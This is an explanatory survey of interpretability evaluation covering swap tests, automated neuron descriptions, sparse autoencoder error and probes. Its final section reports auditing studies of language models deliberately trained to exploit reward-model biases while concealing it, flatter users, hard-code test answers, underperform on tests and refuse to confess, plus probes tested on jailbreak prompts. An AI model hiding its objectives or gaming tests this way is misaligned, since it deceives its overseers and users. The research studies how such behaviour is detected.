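Suppose a layer holds three numbers, r, u and v, and the network outputs r + 2v, so u has no effect on the output. On ordinary inputs, r and u are both 1 if a sentence mentions Anna first and both −1 if it mentions Tom first, while v is always 0, so the output equals r.

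An experimenter now proposes that the sum u + v represents the name. To test this, they start with the "Anna" state (1, 1, 0) and change u + v from 1 to −1, its value in a "Tom" sentence, while keeping u − v fixed. This gives u = 0 and v = −1, so the output changes from 1 to −1, as if the sentence had mentioned Tom first. The reverse swap also works, and the IIA is 100 percent.

But the network never uses u + v to tell Anna from Tom. The swap turned information in u, which doesn't affect the output, into a change in v, which does but never varies by itself. The resulting state, (1, 0, −1), doesn't occur on any ordinary input. The experimenter might reasonably use the swap to control the network, but the explanation of its normal behaviour is wrong.

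In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so a test based on it may reject good explanations. They also attributed the illusions the other team found in practice to that team's training and evaluation methods.

The example shows that a perfect score can be misleading, but not how often this happens in trained networks. An experimenter can look for the problem by swapping u and v separately. Here neither swap changes the output, because the network ignores u, and v has the same value in both sentences. If the reply is right, such a result justifies further investigation but is not a refutation. The experimenter could also check how far the swapped state is from the states the network reaches on its own.

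Swapping whole components avoids this problem, because each component's state is one that some real input produces. But those states may never occur together on a single input. Causal scrubbing, for example, assembled one run of the bracket network from 51 inputs, with no guarantee that any one string would produce all those activations.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

A hypothesis with an imperfect score may be roughly right on every input, or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found signs of the second case in a GPT-2 small model they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10.

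One study of how GPT-2 adds three numbers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to test seven hypotheses at each of the model's 12 layers. Three hypotheses were that the layer holds one of the numbers separately, three were that it holds the sum of two of them, and one was that it holds the total. DAS could find each separate number up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. Between those layers, every hypothesis except the total was only partly accurate, though the one for the sum of the first two numbers did better than those for the other partial sums. That may be because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it can't use the third number while processing the second.

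The hypothesis about the total scored 100 percent at every layer, even where the network hadn't yet added anything, because swapping in enough information to determine another input's total always produces that input's answer, whether or not the network has computed the total.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore build a combined model that assigns each input to one of the candidate algorithms or to none. For inputs assigned to none, the combined model specifies no intermediate steps that could be wrong. A researcher could make any explanation perfectly accurate by assigning it fewer inputs, so Pîslar and colleagues report both the IIA and the share of inputs that the explanation covers.

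For example, suppose "add the first two numbers first" worked on 60 percent of inputs and "add the last two first" worked on another 30 percent. Combining them could cover 90 percent of inputs accurately, while either algorithm alone would cover fewer inputs or be less accurate. Pîslar and colleagues found that combined models covered more inputs than single ones at every level of accuracy, both on the addition task and on a Boolean logic task.

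Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the failures to find out what is missing from a hypothesis. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate the formula

(P and Q) or R

where P and Q each say that two symbols in the input differ, and R says that two others match. Each of the three was true half the time. The network was right on 99.7 percent of test inputs, and the researchers set aside those it got wrong, so that a failed swap would reflect a problem with the explanation.

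They began with a deliberately incomplete hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a place in layer 7 where this hypothesis had an IIA of about 78 percent. That score is far above chance but hard to interpret. Li and colleagues distrust such intermediate scores, partly because of the dispute over subspaces.

A place that holds only R would score about the same. A swap there gives the network a new value of R but leaves its own value of "P and Q" unchanged. If the new R is true, the network answers "true", as the hypothesis predicts. If it is false, the prediction is correct only when the two inputs agree on "P and Q", which happens five eighths of the time. The expected score is therefore

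½ + ½ × ⅝ = 13/16 ≈ 81 percent

Looking at which swaps fail can reveal this explanation, even though the overall score can't. Li and colleagues draw a graph in which each input is a point, and connect two inputs if swapping in either direction gives the predicted result. They then search for a large set of inputs in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are connected. In nearly all the inputs in this set, "P and Q" was false, so the answer depended only on R. In most of the remaining inputs, "P and Q" was true. Swaps within either set usually succeeded, while swaps between the two sets often failed.

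The researchers therefore added "P and Q" as a variable. Using DAS, they then found a nearly perfect match at another place in layer 7 and a partial match in layer 5. When they repeated the procedure on the partial match, they identified P as another variable.

Anyone who searches for inputs on which a hypothesis works will probably find some, even by chance. To guard against this, Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a new input belongs to the set on which the hypothesis works. One classifier used the truth values of P, Q and R, and another used features from a sparse autoencoder. Both worked on unseen inputs and largely agreed, so the division between the sets wasn't due to chance. It was also easy to interpret because the researchers had only three properties to consider. In a language model answering ordinary questions, the property that separates successes from failures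 may be one that nobody has named.

### How many swaps are enough

Researchers usually estimate scores like these from a few thousand swaps and report them without error bounds. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and swaps, and works out how far the estimate could be from the true average. If every swap scores between 0 and 1, the estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of swaps n satisfies

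n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Keeping the error to at most five percentage points with 95 percent confidence requires 738 swaps, and keeping it to at most one point requires 18,445.

That formula holds only if the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. Researchers often check the results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good, which makes a lucky result more likely. Asiaee also gives bounds that remain valid however often the researcher checks. With the simplest of these, the margin after 1,000 swaps is 9.5 percentage points instead of 4.3.

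A better version uses imaginary bets. For each possible value of the true score, a gambler bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying their money by 20, so the researcher can rule out any value for which this happens. When nearly all swaps succeed, the gambler can win quickly against values that are too low. In Asiaee's experiments, this method reduced the number of swaps needed by a factor of 10 to 30.

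A researcher who finds a failure will want to try more swaps like it, but this would make the average too pessimistic, so the researcher weights the results. If a type of swap makes up 1 percent of the stated distribution but 10 percent of the swaps tested, each result of that type counts for a tenth as much. The researcher also keeps taking some swaps from the original distribution so that no single result gets a very large weight.

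A claim that an explanation fits a network is relative to the distribution of swaps used to test it. For example, an experimenter may swap each variable of the high-level model with a probability of 10 percent or 50 percent. The 50 percent test is much more severe because it often changes many variables at once, so an explanation can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Asiaee found this sensitivity in tests on networks that classify handwritten digits and on the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. Some high scores held up, but some apparent differences between methods were too small for the data to support.

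Asiaee's bounds cover only sampling error. If the same swaps are used to train and test a rotation, the score will be too high, and the formula doesn't correct for that. The bounds also can't show that a swap worked through the network's usual route, since u + v would receive an excellent certificate in the example with Anna and Tom.

Random swaps can miss rare failures. If one swap in 10,000 fails, there is a 37 percent chance that 10,000 random swaps will all succeed. Concentrating on the cases most likely to fail improves the odds of finding a failure, provided the researcher has some idea which cases those are. Successful swaps on inputs from the stated distribution, however many, put no bound on the failure rate for inputs outside it.

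## How much short descriptions and sparse dictionaries leave out

A swap test evaluates one explanation of one task, but researchers studying large language models often label every neuron or direction first and look for tasks later. Some have tried to measure how much a one-sentence description of a single unit leaves out, and others how much a sparse autoencoder leaves out when it reconstructs a whole internal state.

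### One sentence per neuron

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the labelling of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the method's three steps in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes. First, the researchers run GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and pick out those that activate a neuron most. Next, GPT-4, a much larger model, reads such texts along with the activations and writes a short description, like "days of the week". Finally, given only the description and some other text, GPT-4 predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

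Some detail is lost before anyone writes a description. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the method sets negative activations to zero and converts the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10.

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that the predictions capture, so a description needs a score above about 0.71 to capture half. GPT-4's descriptions did this for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent of them, according to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. OpenAI's announcement of the work reports that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, so they captured at least 64 percent of the variation. It also says that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and that most of the well-described neurons weren't very interesting.

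Even these figures depend on which texts the researchers use for scoring. If a neuron is rarely active, a random sample of text contains few examples of what it responds to. The researchers therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on texts about chess and an unpredictable 0 or 2 on all others. The best predictions from the description "chess" alone are 10 for the chess texts and 1 for the rest. These predictions capture 97.6 percent of the variation in activation if half of the test texts are about chess, but only 7.5 percent if one text in 1,000 is. The half-chess mixture is a fair test of whether the description fits the neuron's strongest responses, but it gives little information about what the neuron does on ordinary text.

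### Is there a short description to find?

A low score may mean that no short description fits the neuron, or that GPT-4 failed to find one that does. OpenAI's results suggest that both happen. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, and scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions using the neuron's responses to them.

Tests on artificial units with known descriptions can separate the two explanations. Atkinson and Feucht discuss a related method, SASC, which also has a language model summarise the phrases that most activate a unit. Its developers built units that respond to text according to how close it is to a chosen phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". SASC recovered 88 percent of the phrases, and about 67 percent when the developers restricted the available text or added a lot of noise. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that the figures are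 somewhat too high, because the text came from the same dataset as the phrases. Still, the results suggest that language models can often find a short description when there is one.

Describing directions instead of individual neurons can also raise scores. Bills and colleagues started from random directions in one layer of GPT-2 and repeatedly adjusted each direction to fit its own description better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. So the layer contains directions that a sentence can describe fairly well. But the procedure selects directions for being easy to describe, and later layers may not use them as variables.

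OpenAI's method for describing neurons doesn't normally consider their effects on later layers. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. The description "full stops" would score equally well in both cases.

Bills and colleagues defined a second score that does take the neuron's effects into account. The experimenter replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much GPT-2's output changes, then repeats this with the neuron's average activation:

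score = 1 − (change with predicted activations) / (change with average activation)

A score of 1 means the predictions can stand in for the real activations, and a score of 0 means they are no better than a constant. Atkinson and Feucht call this score the gold standard, but it takes a lot of computation. The researchers mostly used the correlation instead, which they found a reasonable proxy.

### False alarms and misses

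A description can fail by covering inputs that don't activate the neuron or by missing inputs that do. Bills and colleagues found a neuron that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers report that a description covering every "stop" still scored highly. Most of the test texts either strongly activated the neuron or were unrelated to it, so they contained few ordinary uses of "stop" that could expose the mistake. The research group EleutherAI also considers the score biased towards recall, meaning that it rewards descriptions for covering whatever activates the unit more than it penalises them for covering too much.

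Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, looked for both kinds of failure in 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each description, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. If the description is right, the neuron should be active on all of these sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether these fit the description. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent valid.

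On average, the neurons were active on only 64 percent of the phrases that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only half of the text that activated the neurons. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't predict a better result (the correlation was −0.1).

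Huang and colleagues explain how a poor description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. GPT-4's score comes from ten texts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones, and the mistake shows up only if one of the random texts mentions 2001. If one text in 10,000 mentions 2001, the chance of catching the mistake is about one in 2,000.

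Their own test is strict in a different way, because it counts any activation above zero. A description that fits a neuron's strong responses but not its weak ones would score well under the first method and poorly under theirs.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the described neurons affect how GPT-2 uses a concept. They used interchange interventions on tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming a capital city. In a task about years, for instance, the prompt "The year after 2023 is" should produce 2001 if the values of the neurons that supposedly hold the year are replaced with their values from a prompt about 2000. For most tasks, swapping the values of neurons whose descriptions matched the concept had about as much effect as doing so for the same number of random neurons. Neurons related to numbers were the exception. Choosing neurons by how closely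 their activations tracked the relevant words worked much better than choosing them by description.

Neurons may be too small a unit for this test. The researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour, and even the smaller groups that had an effect contained hundreds of neurons. If so, even a correct sentence about one neuron would be a poor guide to what happens when someone edits that neuron.

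Sometimes it isn't clear which inputs a description covers. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, since a program has a definite output for every input. Many descriptions would probably become longer and harder to read, but "related to pizza" is so short partly because the reader has to decide what it covers.

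### What a neuron does when it is only slightly active

Descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations would be good enough if those activations accounted for most of its effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this in ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then calculated how much of each neuron's total effect came from the images that activated it most.

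| Images, starting with the strongest activations | Average share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top half | 77.5% |

An image in the top 15 has nearly nine times as much effect as an average image, but 15 images are so few that their combined effect is tiny. One well-known method for describing neurons looks only at those 15 images, and another looks at the top 100. The top images account for a somewhat larger share of the effect near the network's output, where the top 10 percent account for 39 percent.

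These figures may overstate the importance of weak activations. As Redwood Research pointed out, zeroing a unit may have an effect only because later layers are tuned to its usual value. Replacing the activation with its average would largely avoid this problem.

The weak activations do sometimes have a meaning of their own, though. One of ResNet-50's neurons responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to animals that look like dogs. An interpreter who saw only its top images would call it a snow neuron. Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, for example

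predicted activation = w₁ P(snow | image) + w₂ P(dog | image)

where a separate model estimates the probability that each concept is present. They choose up to ten concepts and fit the weights over the whole range of activations. When they replaced real activations with predicted ones, these descriptions scored more than three times as high as earlier ones. They are also longer. A list of ten weighted concepts can capture much more than one phrase, so part of the gain comes from allowing a greater description length.

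### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still score descriptions by the correlation between predicted and real activations. *NeuronScope* (2026), which has several language models work together to describe polysemantic neurons, does this on data held back from the models that write the descriptions. But newer scores can't be ranked directly against those for GPT-2, because research groups use different units, test data and models to make the predictions.

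*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) scores descriptions of neurons in image networks on an entire test set of 10,000 images, so weak activations count too. For most methods, it averages scores over all 2,048 neurons in a layer of ResNet-50. For MAIA, an expensive method in which a language model designs its own experiments, it averages over 100 randomly chosen neurons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses Google's Gemini Flash to predict the activations of directions from a sparse autoencoder. It reports that choices about how to produce and score the descriptions account for most of the variance in scores. If that is right, a higher score in a newer paper may reflect a different procedure more than a better description.

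The choice of metric also matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) shows that asking people whether a description fits a neuron's most activating inputs measures only recall, so the description "a photograph" would get a perfect score for every neuron in ResNet-50. Another common metric avoids this by dividing the number of inputs where the concept is present and the neuron is active by the number where at least one of these is true.

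Test data can also contain patterns that reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports such structural shortcuts in data for evaluating automated descriptions. It also checks the effect of sampling by splitting the test texts in half 2,000 times and counting how often the two halves give different best descriptions for a unit. If the results often differ, the choice of best description depends largely on which texts were sampled.

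Using the same model to write a description and to predict activations from it is also risky. Oikarinen and Weng point out that the two steps may share a misunderstanding, in which case the description would score well but mislead everyone else. Bills and colleagues had looked into this possibility and found that people did prefer higher-scoring descriptions.

### What the sparse autoencoder's loss allows

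Researchers now also write such descriptions for the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that dictionaries for the largest Llama 3.1 models could easily have hundreds of millions of entries, if not billions. Even perfect descriptions of every entry would omit whatever part of the internal state the dictionary fails to reproduce.

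Let x be an internal state, x̂ the autoencoder's approximation of it, and zᵢ the activity of entry i, the number that multiplies that entry's direction in the sum. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so that the autoencoder uses only a few entries at a time. The number λ sets how strong this penalty is relative to the error, and β plays a similar role in the information bottleneck.

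The reconstruction error e = x − x̂ can have several sources. The dictionary may lack an entry for something the network represents, or the network may represent something in a form that isn't a sum of a few directions. Some of the state may also be noise.

Even a perfect dictionary leaves an error because the penalty shrinks the activities. Suppose a state is 3 times a single entry's direction, which has length 1. The autoencoder minimises (3 − z)² + λz, where z is the entry's activity, so z = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the activity is 2.5 instead of 3, and half a unit of the state ends up in the error even though the autoencoder uses the right entry. To avoid this shrinkage, Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty and kept only the k most active entries, setting the others to zero.

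A small error is not enough to make a dictionary a good summary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reproduce every state with just one active entry, by having an entry for each possible state. It would have zero error and perfect sparsity, but it would only be a list of states. Having so few active entries would hide the fact that nothing had been simplified, just as storing a whole dataset in a single number would.

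For dictionaries of realistic size, Gao and colleagues found a regular pattern. They trained one with 16 million entries on GPT-4's internal states, along with many smaller ones. The error fell steadily as the dictionaries grew, but the formula that best fits the results includes a part that no number of entries removes. As a share of the variation in GPT-4's states, that part is

exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

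This is about 20 percent with 32 entries active at a time and 18 percent with 128. Nobody can train an infinite dictionary to check these figures, and a different formula might also fit. Gao and colleagues hadn't initially expected such a limit. They suggested that the states might contain unstructured noise, or structure that sparse dictionaries don't capture.

### An error with a pattern

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of a sparse autoencoder's error is easy to predict, whereas pure noise should be hard to predict. They collected about 247,000 internal states at a time from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two families of open language models, and fitted linear formulas that predict the error from the original state. On states they hadn't used for fitting, a formula for the size of the error usually captured between 70 and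 95 percent of the variation. Formulas for the full error, including its direction, captured between 15 and 72 percent depending on the autoencoder, and typically about half.

Missing dictionary entries could explain the predictable half of the error. Suppose a state is the sum of four features and the dictionary has entries for only three. The error is then the fourth feature's direction multiplied by its strength, and we may be able to predict it from the state with a linear formula. Consistent with this, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew. Engels and colleagues also cite Bussmann and colleagues, who found that larger dictionaries contain some new features as well as more specific versions of old ones, such as "fat giraffe" for "giraffe".

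The other, unpredictable half stayed about the same size in the middle layers of the Gemma models as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, as long as the number of active entries was fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on each half separately, the one for the unpredictable half reproduced its data less accurately and had entries that were harder to interpret. This half therefore probably contains fewer features that a bigger dictionary would capture.

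However, when the researchers inserted each part of the error into the model separately, both made the model's predictions worse in proportion to their size. They also tried two ways of recovering the unpredictable part. Choosing the active entries by a slower, more careful search hardly reduced it. Using the output of an autoencoder from an earlier part of the network to predict what was missing helped more, but some of the error remained.

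Autoencoder errors probably do about as much damage as other errors of the same size along directions that the model uses. According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee (2024) found that replacing a state with its reconstruction raised a model's loss more than moving the state the same distance in a random direction, which suggested that autoencoders preferentially lose what the model needs. The effect disappeared in two later studies that used the difference between two real internal states as the comparison direction. The likely reason is that a model's states hardly vary along many random directions, and changes along those directions have little effect on later layers.

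### When 98 percent is a low score

To measure how much the missing part matters to the model's output, researchers replace an internal state with its reconstruction and let the model continue. They often report the share of loss recovered:

(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the original model's loss, L_SAE is its loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ is its loss with the whole state set to zero. For GPT-4 and the dictionary of 16 million entries, the result was 98.2 percent.

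Gao and colleagues put that number in a footnote because they think it is misleading. The baseline sets the whole state to zero, which makes the model perform very badly, so even a poor result looks good by comparison, as with the scores for the bracket network. They preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss, which came to 10 percent of the computation used to train GPT-4.

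Invented figures show how both numbers can be true. Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.00, the reconstruction raises it to 2.18, and zeroing the state raises it to 12.00. The share recovered is 9.82/10, or 98.2 percent. Now suppose that the loss of a model depends on its training computation C according to

loss = 1.7 + 0.3 (C₀/C)^0.2

where C₀ is the computation used for the original. A loss of 2.18 requires (C₀/C)^0.2 to be 1.6, so C₀/C is about 10.5. The reconstruction has undone the benefit of roughly nine tenths of the training.

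The last small improvements in loss take the most computation. Under the same formula, a weaker model whose loss rises from 4.00 to 4.18 would need only about 1.5 times as much computation to return to 4.00. The increase is 0.18 for both the weaker and the stronger model, so a linear scale also understates the damage to the stronger one.

Expressing the damage as training computation requires a reliable formula linking loss to computation, which is hard to get for most models. Also, "10 percent of the computation" doesn't mean that the dictionary contains 10 percent of GPT-4's concepts. A damaged large model and an intact small one may have the same average loss but fail on very different texts.

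All these figures are for a dictionary at a single layer. Tracing a computation through the network requires dictionaries at several layers, and their errors may add up.

The GPT-4 result is from 2024, and a similar result for a newer model could be better or worse. Methods for training autoencoders have improved, but Gao and colleagues found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

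### Good enough for what?

A dictionary can be a poor replacement for an internal state and still be useful. Gao and colleagues say that the goal is to find features that help with applications, not to get the best combination of accuracy and sparsity. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has recognised the language of a text needs one good entry for that, and may not care how well the dictionary captures the rest of the state. Reconstruction error doesn't measure whether dictionaries have helped people audit models.

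Gao and colleagues therefore measured usefulness in two other ways. They looked for the single dictionary entry that best solved each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising a text's sentiment or language. They also removed entries one at a time to see whether each affected only a few of the model's predictions. Larger dictionaries generally did better on both tests, which supports the view that dictionaries improve with size even though some error remains. However, the first test relies on researchers knowing which features a model should have.

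The best dictionary sometimes depended on the measure used. With more entries active at a time, the error fell and results on the classification tasks improved up to a point, but simple patterns of words described the individual entries less well. Readable entries and an accurate replacement for the state therefore call for different settings.

A usable dictionary doesn't guarantee usable descriptions of its entries. A pattern of words predicted when one entry would be active with 97 percent precision and 56 percent recall. For another entry, the figures were 6 and 5 percent. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* acknowledges that many entries are active with no clear pattern, or on text unrelated to the concept they usually seem to represent, and that there are no good ways to check whether an interpretation is valid. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that a newer way of evaluating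 entries reveals previously hidden polysemanticity and redundancy.

How much of an internal state a summary leaves out doesn't determine whether the omission matters for a particular question. Suppose the state holds two independent numbers, u with a variance of 9 and v with a variance of 1, and later layers use only v. A summary that keeps only u captures 90 percent of the total variance but nothing that affects the output, which could be predicted perfectly from v alone.

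Rare features are especially easy to lose. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million and makes up half of the state's squared length on that token. Leaving it out adds only one part in two million to the average error, so giving it a dictionary entry barely reduces the training loss, however much the feature matters to the interpreter.

An interpreter with a specific question can test whether the error matters to it. Because adding e to the reconstruction restores the original state exactly, the interpreter can keep the reconstruction from one input, add the error from another, and see whether the model's answer to the question changes. If it does, the dictionary left out something relevant, however small the error was. If the answer almost never changes, even a large error may be safe to ignore for that question and those inputs. As with other swaps, some combined states may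 be ones that no real input produces, so a changed answer is a reason to examine the error more closely rather than proof that the model normally relies on it.

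## Summaries of internal state in audits of deployed models

Testing whether a dictionary's error matters requires a specific question, but someone auditing a language model before release often doesn't know what to ask. They want to know whether the model has learned to do anything its developers would object to. A very incomplete summary can be good enough for this purpose if it points to the problem.

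### Searching for a planted objective

We can score an audit only if somebody already knows the right answer. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) therefore planted an objective in a language model and asked teams of people to find it. Developers often train language models using reward models, which are networks that score the language model's answers. Marks and colleagues taught their model that reward models have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective.

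Four teams are too few to show which tools helped, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced the teams with an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled the findings, which raised the rate to 42 percent.

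Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to the agent winning the auditing game. In one run, the agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it with a further check. The internal summary only had to suggest something worth checking, not explain how the model worked. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so its success rate may overstate how well it would do on other problems.

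### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A tool that helps find one planted objective might be useless for another. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to show one of 14 behaviours. Some were obvious, like flattering the user, while others appeared only in certain situations, like giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, using either example conversations or fictional documents that described the model behaving like this. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good answers alone or those examples plus penalties for confessing. Combining the 14 behaviours with the two methods at each step gave 56 models. For each model and each set of tools, an AI agent made 16 attempts to identify the behaviour.

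The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the model. It used a second model to write many varied openings for a text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent.

Tools that used the internal state helped much less. On models that had learned from documents and had milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models that had been penalised for confessing, they made the agent slightly worse.

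Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose active entries included some for AI governance and criticism of government. But two of the tools that used only the model's outputs succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

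These results depend on how the agent used a summary as well as on what the summary contained. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The autoencoder had an active entry for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating, though a better investigator might have followed up on that entry.

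The choice of inputs may also matter. The autoencoder tool summarised the model's state on 50 generic prompts, which may never trigger a behaviour that depends on the user working at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped to find one such behaviour, which the researchers had planted. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the planting method. With this tool, the model invented users who said they worked for Anthropic.

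But Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game from 2025 in which access to outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

### A probe for one question

Sometimes the auditor does know what to look for, such as a user's intent to do harm. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 on detecting such intent using Gemma 2 9B. They compared a linear probe on the model's full internal state with probes that could use only the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

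The researchers expected the autoencoder to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that used only a few meaningful entries should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. To test this, they trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some of them wrapped in jailbreaks (text meant to get a model to comply with a harmful request). They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

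The score was the probability that a probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single autoencoder entry did not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 entries was almost perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

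Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the state. It performed worse than a probe on the original state, by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Much like the simplified bracket-matching network, the reconstruction had lost information that hardly mattered for familiar inputs but mattered more for unfamiliar ones.

A summary built to detect one property can beat a general one because it learns from labelled examples of that property and doesn't have to preserve anything else. Suppose harmful intent is an equally weighted sum of 100 independent properties, and the dictionary has a perfect entry for each. A probe restricted to 20 entries can capture only 20 percent of the variation in harmful intent, but a linear probe without that restriction can add up all 100 properties.

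Smith and colleagues consider this one possible explanation of their result. The dictionary may also have lacked the right entries or learned distorted versions of them, in which case better training might help. Or the accidental patterns may have had entries of their own that were as clear as those for the useful patterns. The researchers suspect a mixture of these causes.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods could match autoencoders at spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, though they don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong alternative for comparison. Smith and colleagues also cite work by Apollo Research in which linear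 probes did better at detecting deception.

An Anthropic team did find a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology, when the probe could use each entry's highest activity anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues tried this and gained little, perhaps because Gemma gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's message. They gave autoencoder research a lower priority, but they don't think autoencoders are useless.

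An autoencoder had improved the researchers' own experiment. One of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks. Only the harmless examples included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

The probe's advantage depends on knowing what to look for and having labels in advance. A team looking for the objective that Marks and colleagues planted couldn't have trained a probe for it, because nobody on the team knew that it involved reward models. Auditors might learn what to look for from a general dictionary, and can then train a probe to detect it.

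### The words a model is ready to say

Another way to summarise a state without knowing the question is to list the words it makes the model more likely to say, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces a method for this called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

Suppose an experimenter changes the internal state at some layer very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final state, from which the model calculates a score for every possible next token. For a small enough change the effect is approximately linear, so a matrix of derivatives can describe it. The researchers average this matrix over a thousand texts, and over the current position and all later ones:

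J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

Multiplying a state by J and then applying the model's usual step for turning a final state into scores gives a ranked list of words. Each word in the vocabulary also has its own direction at each layer.

The averaging is meant to separate the model's general tendency to say a word from whatever it uses the state for in one text. It also removes effects that cancel out across contexts. If a direction makes "spider" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens doesn't show it.

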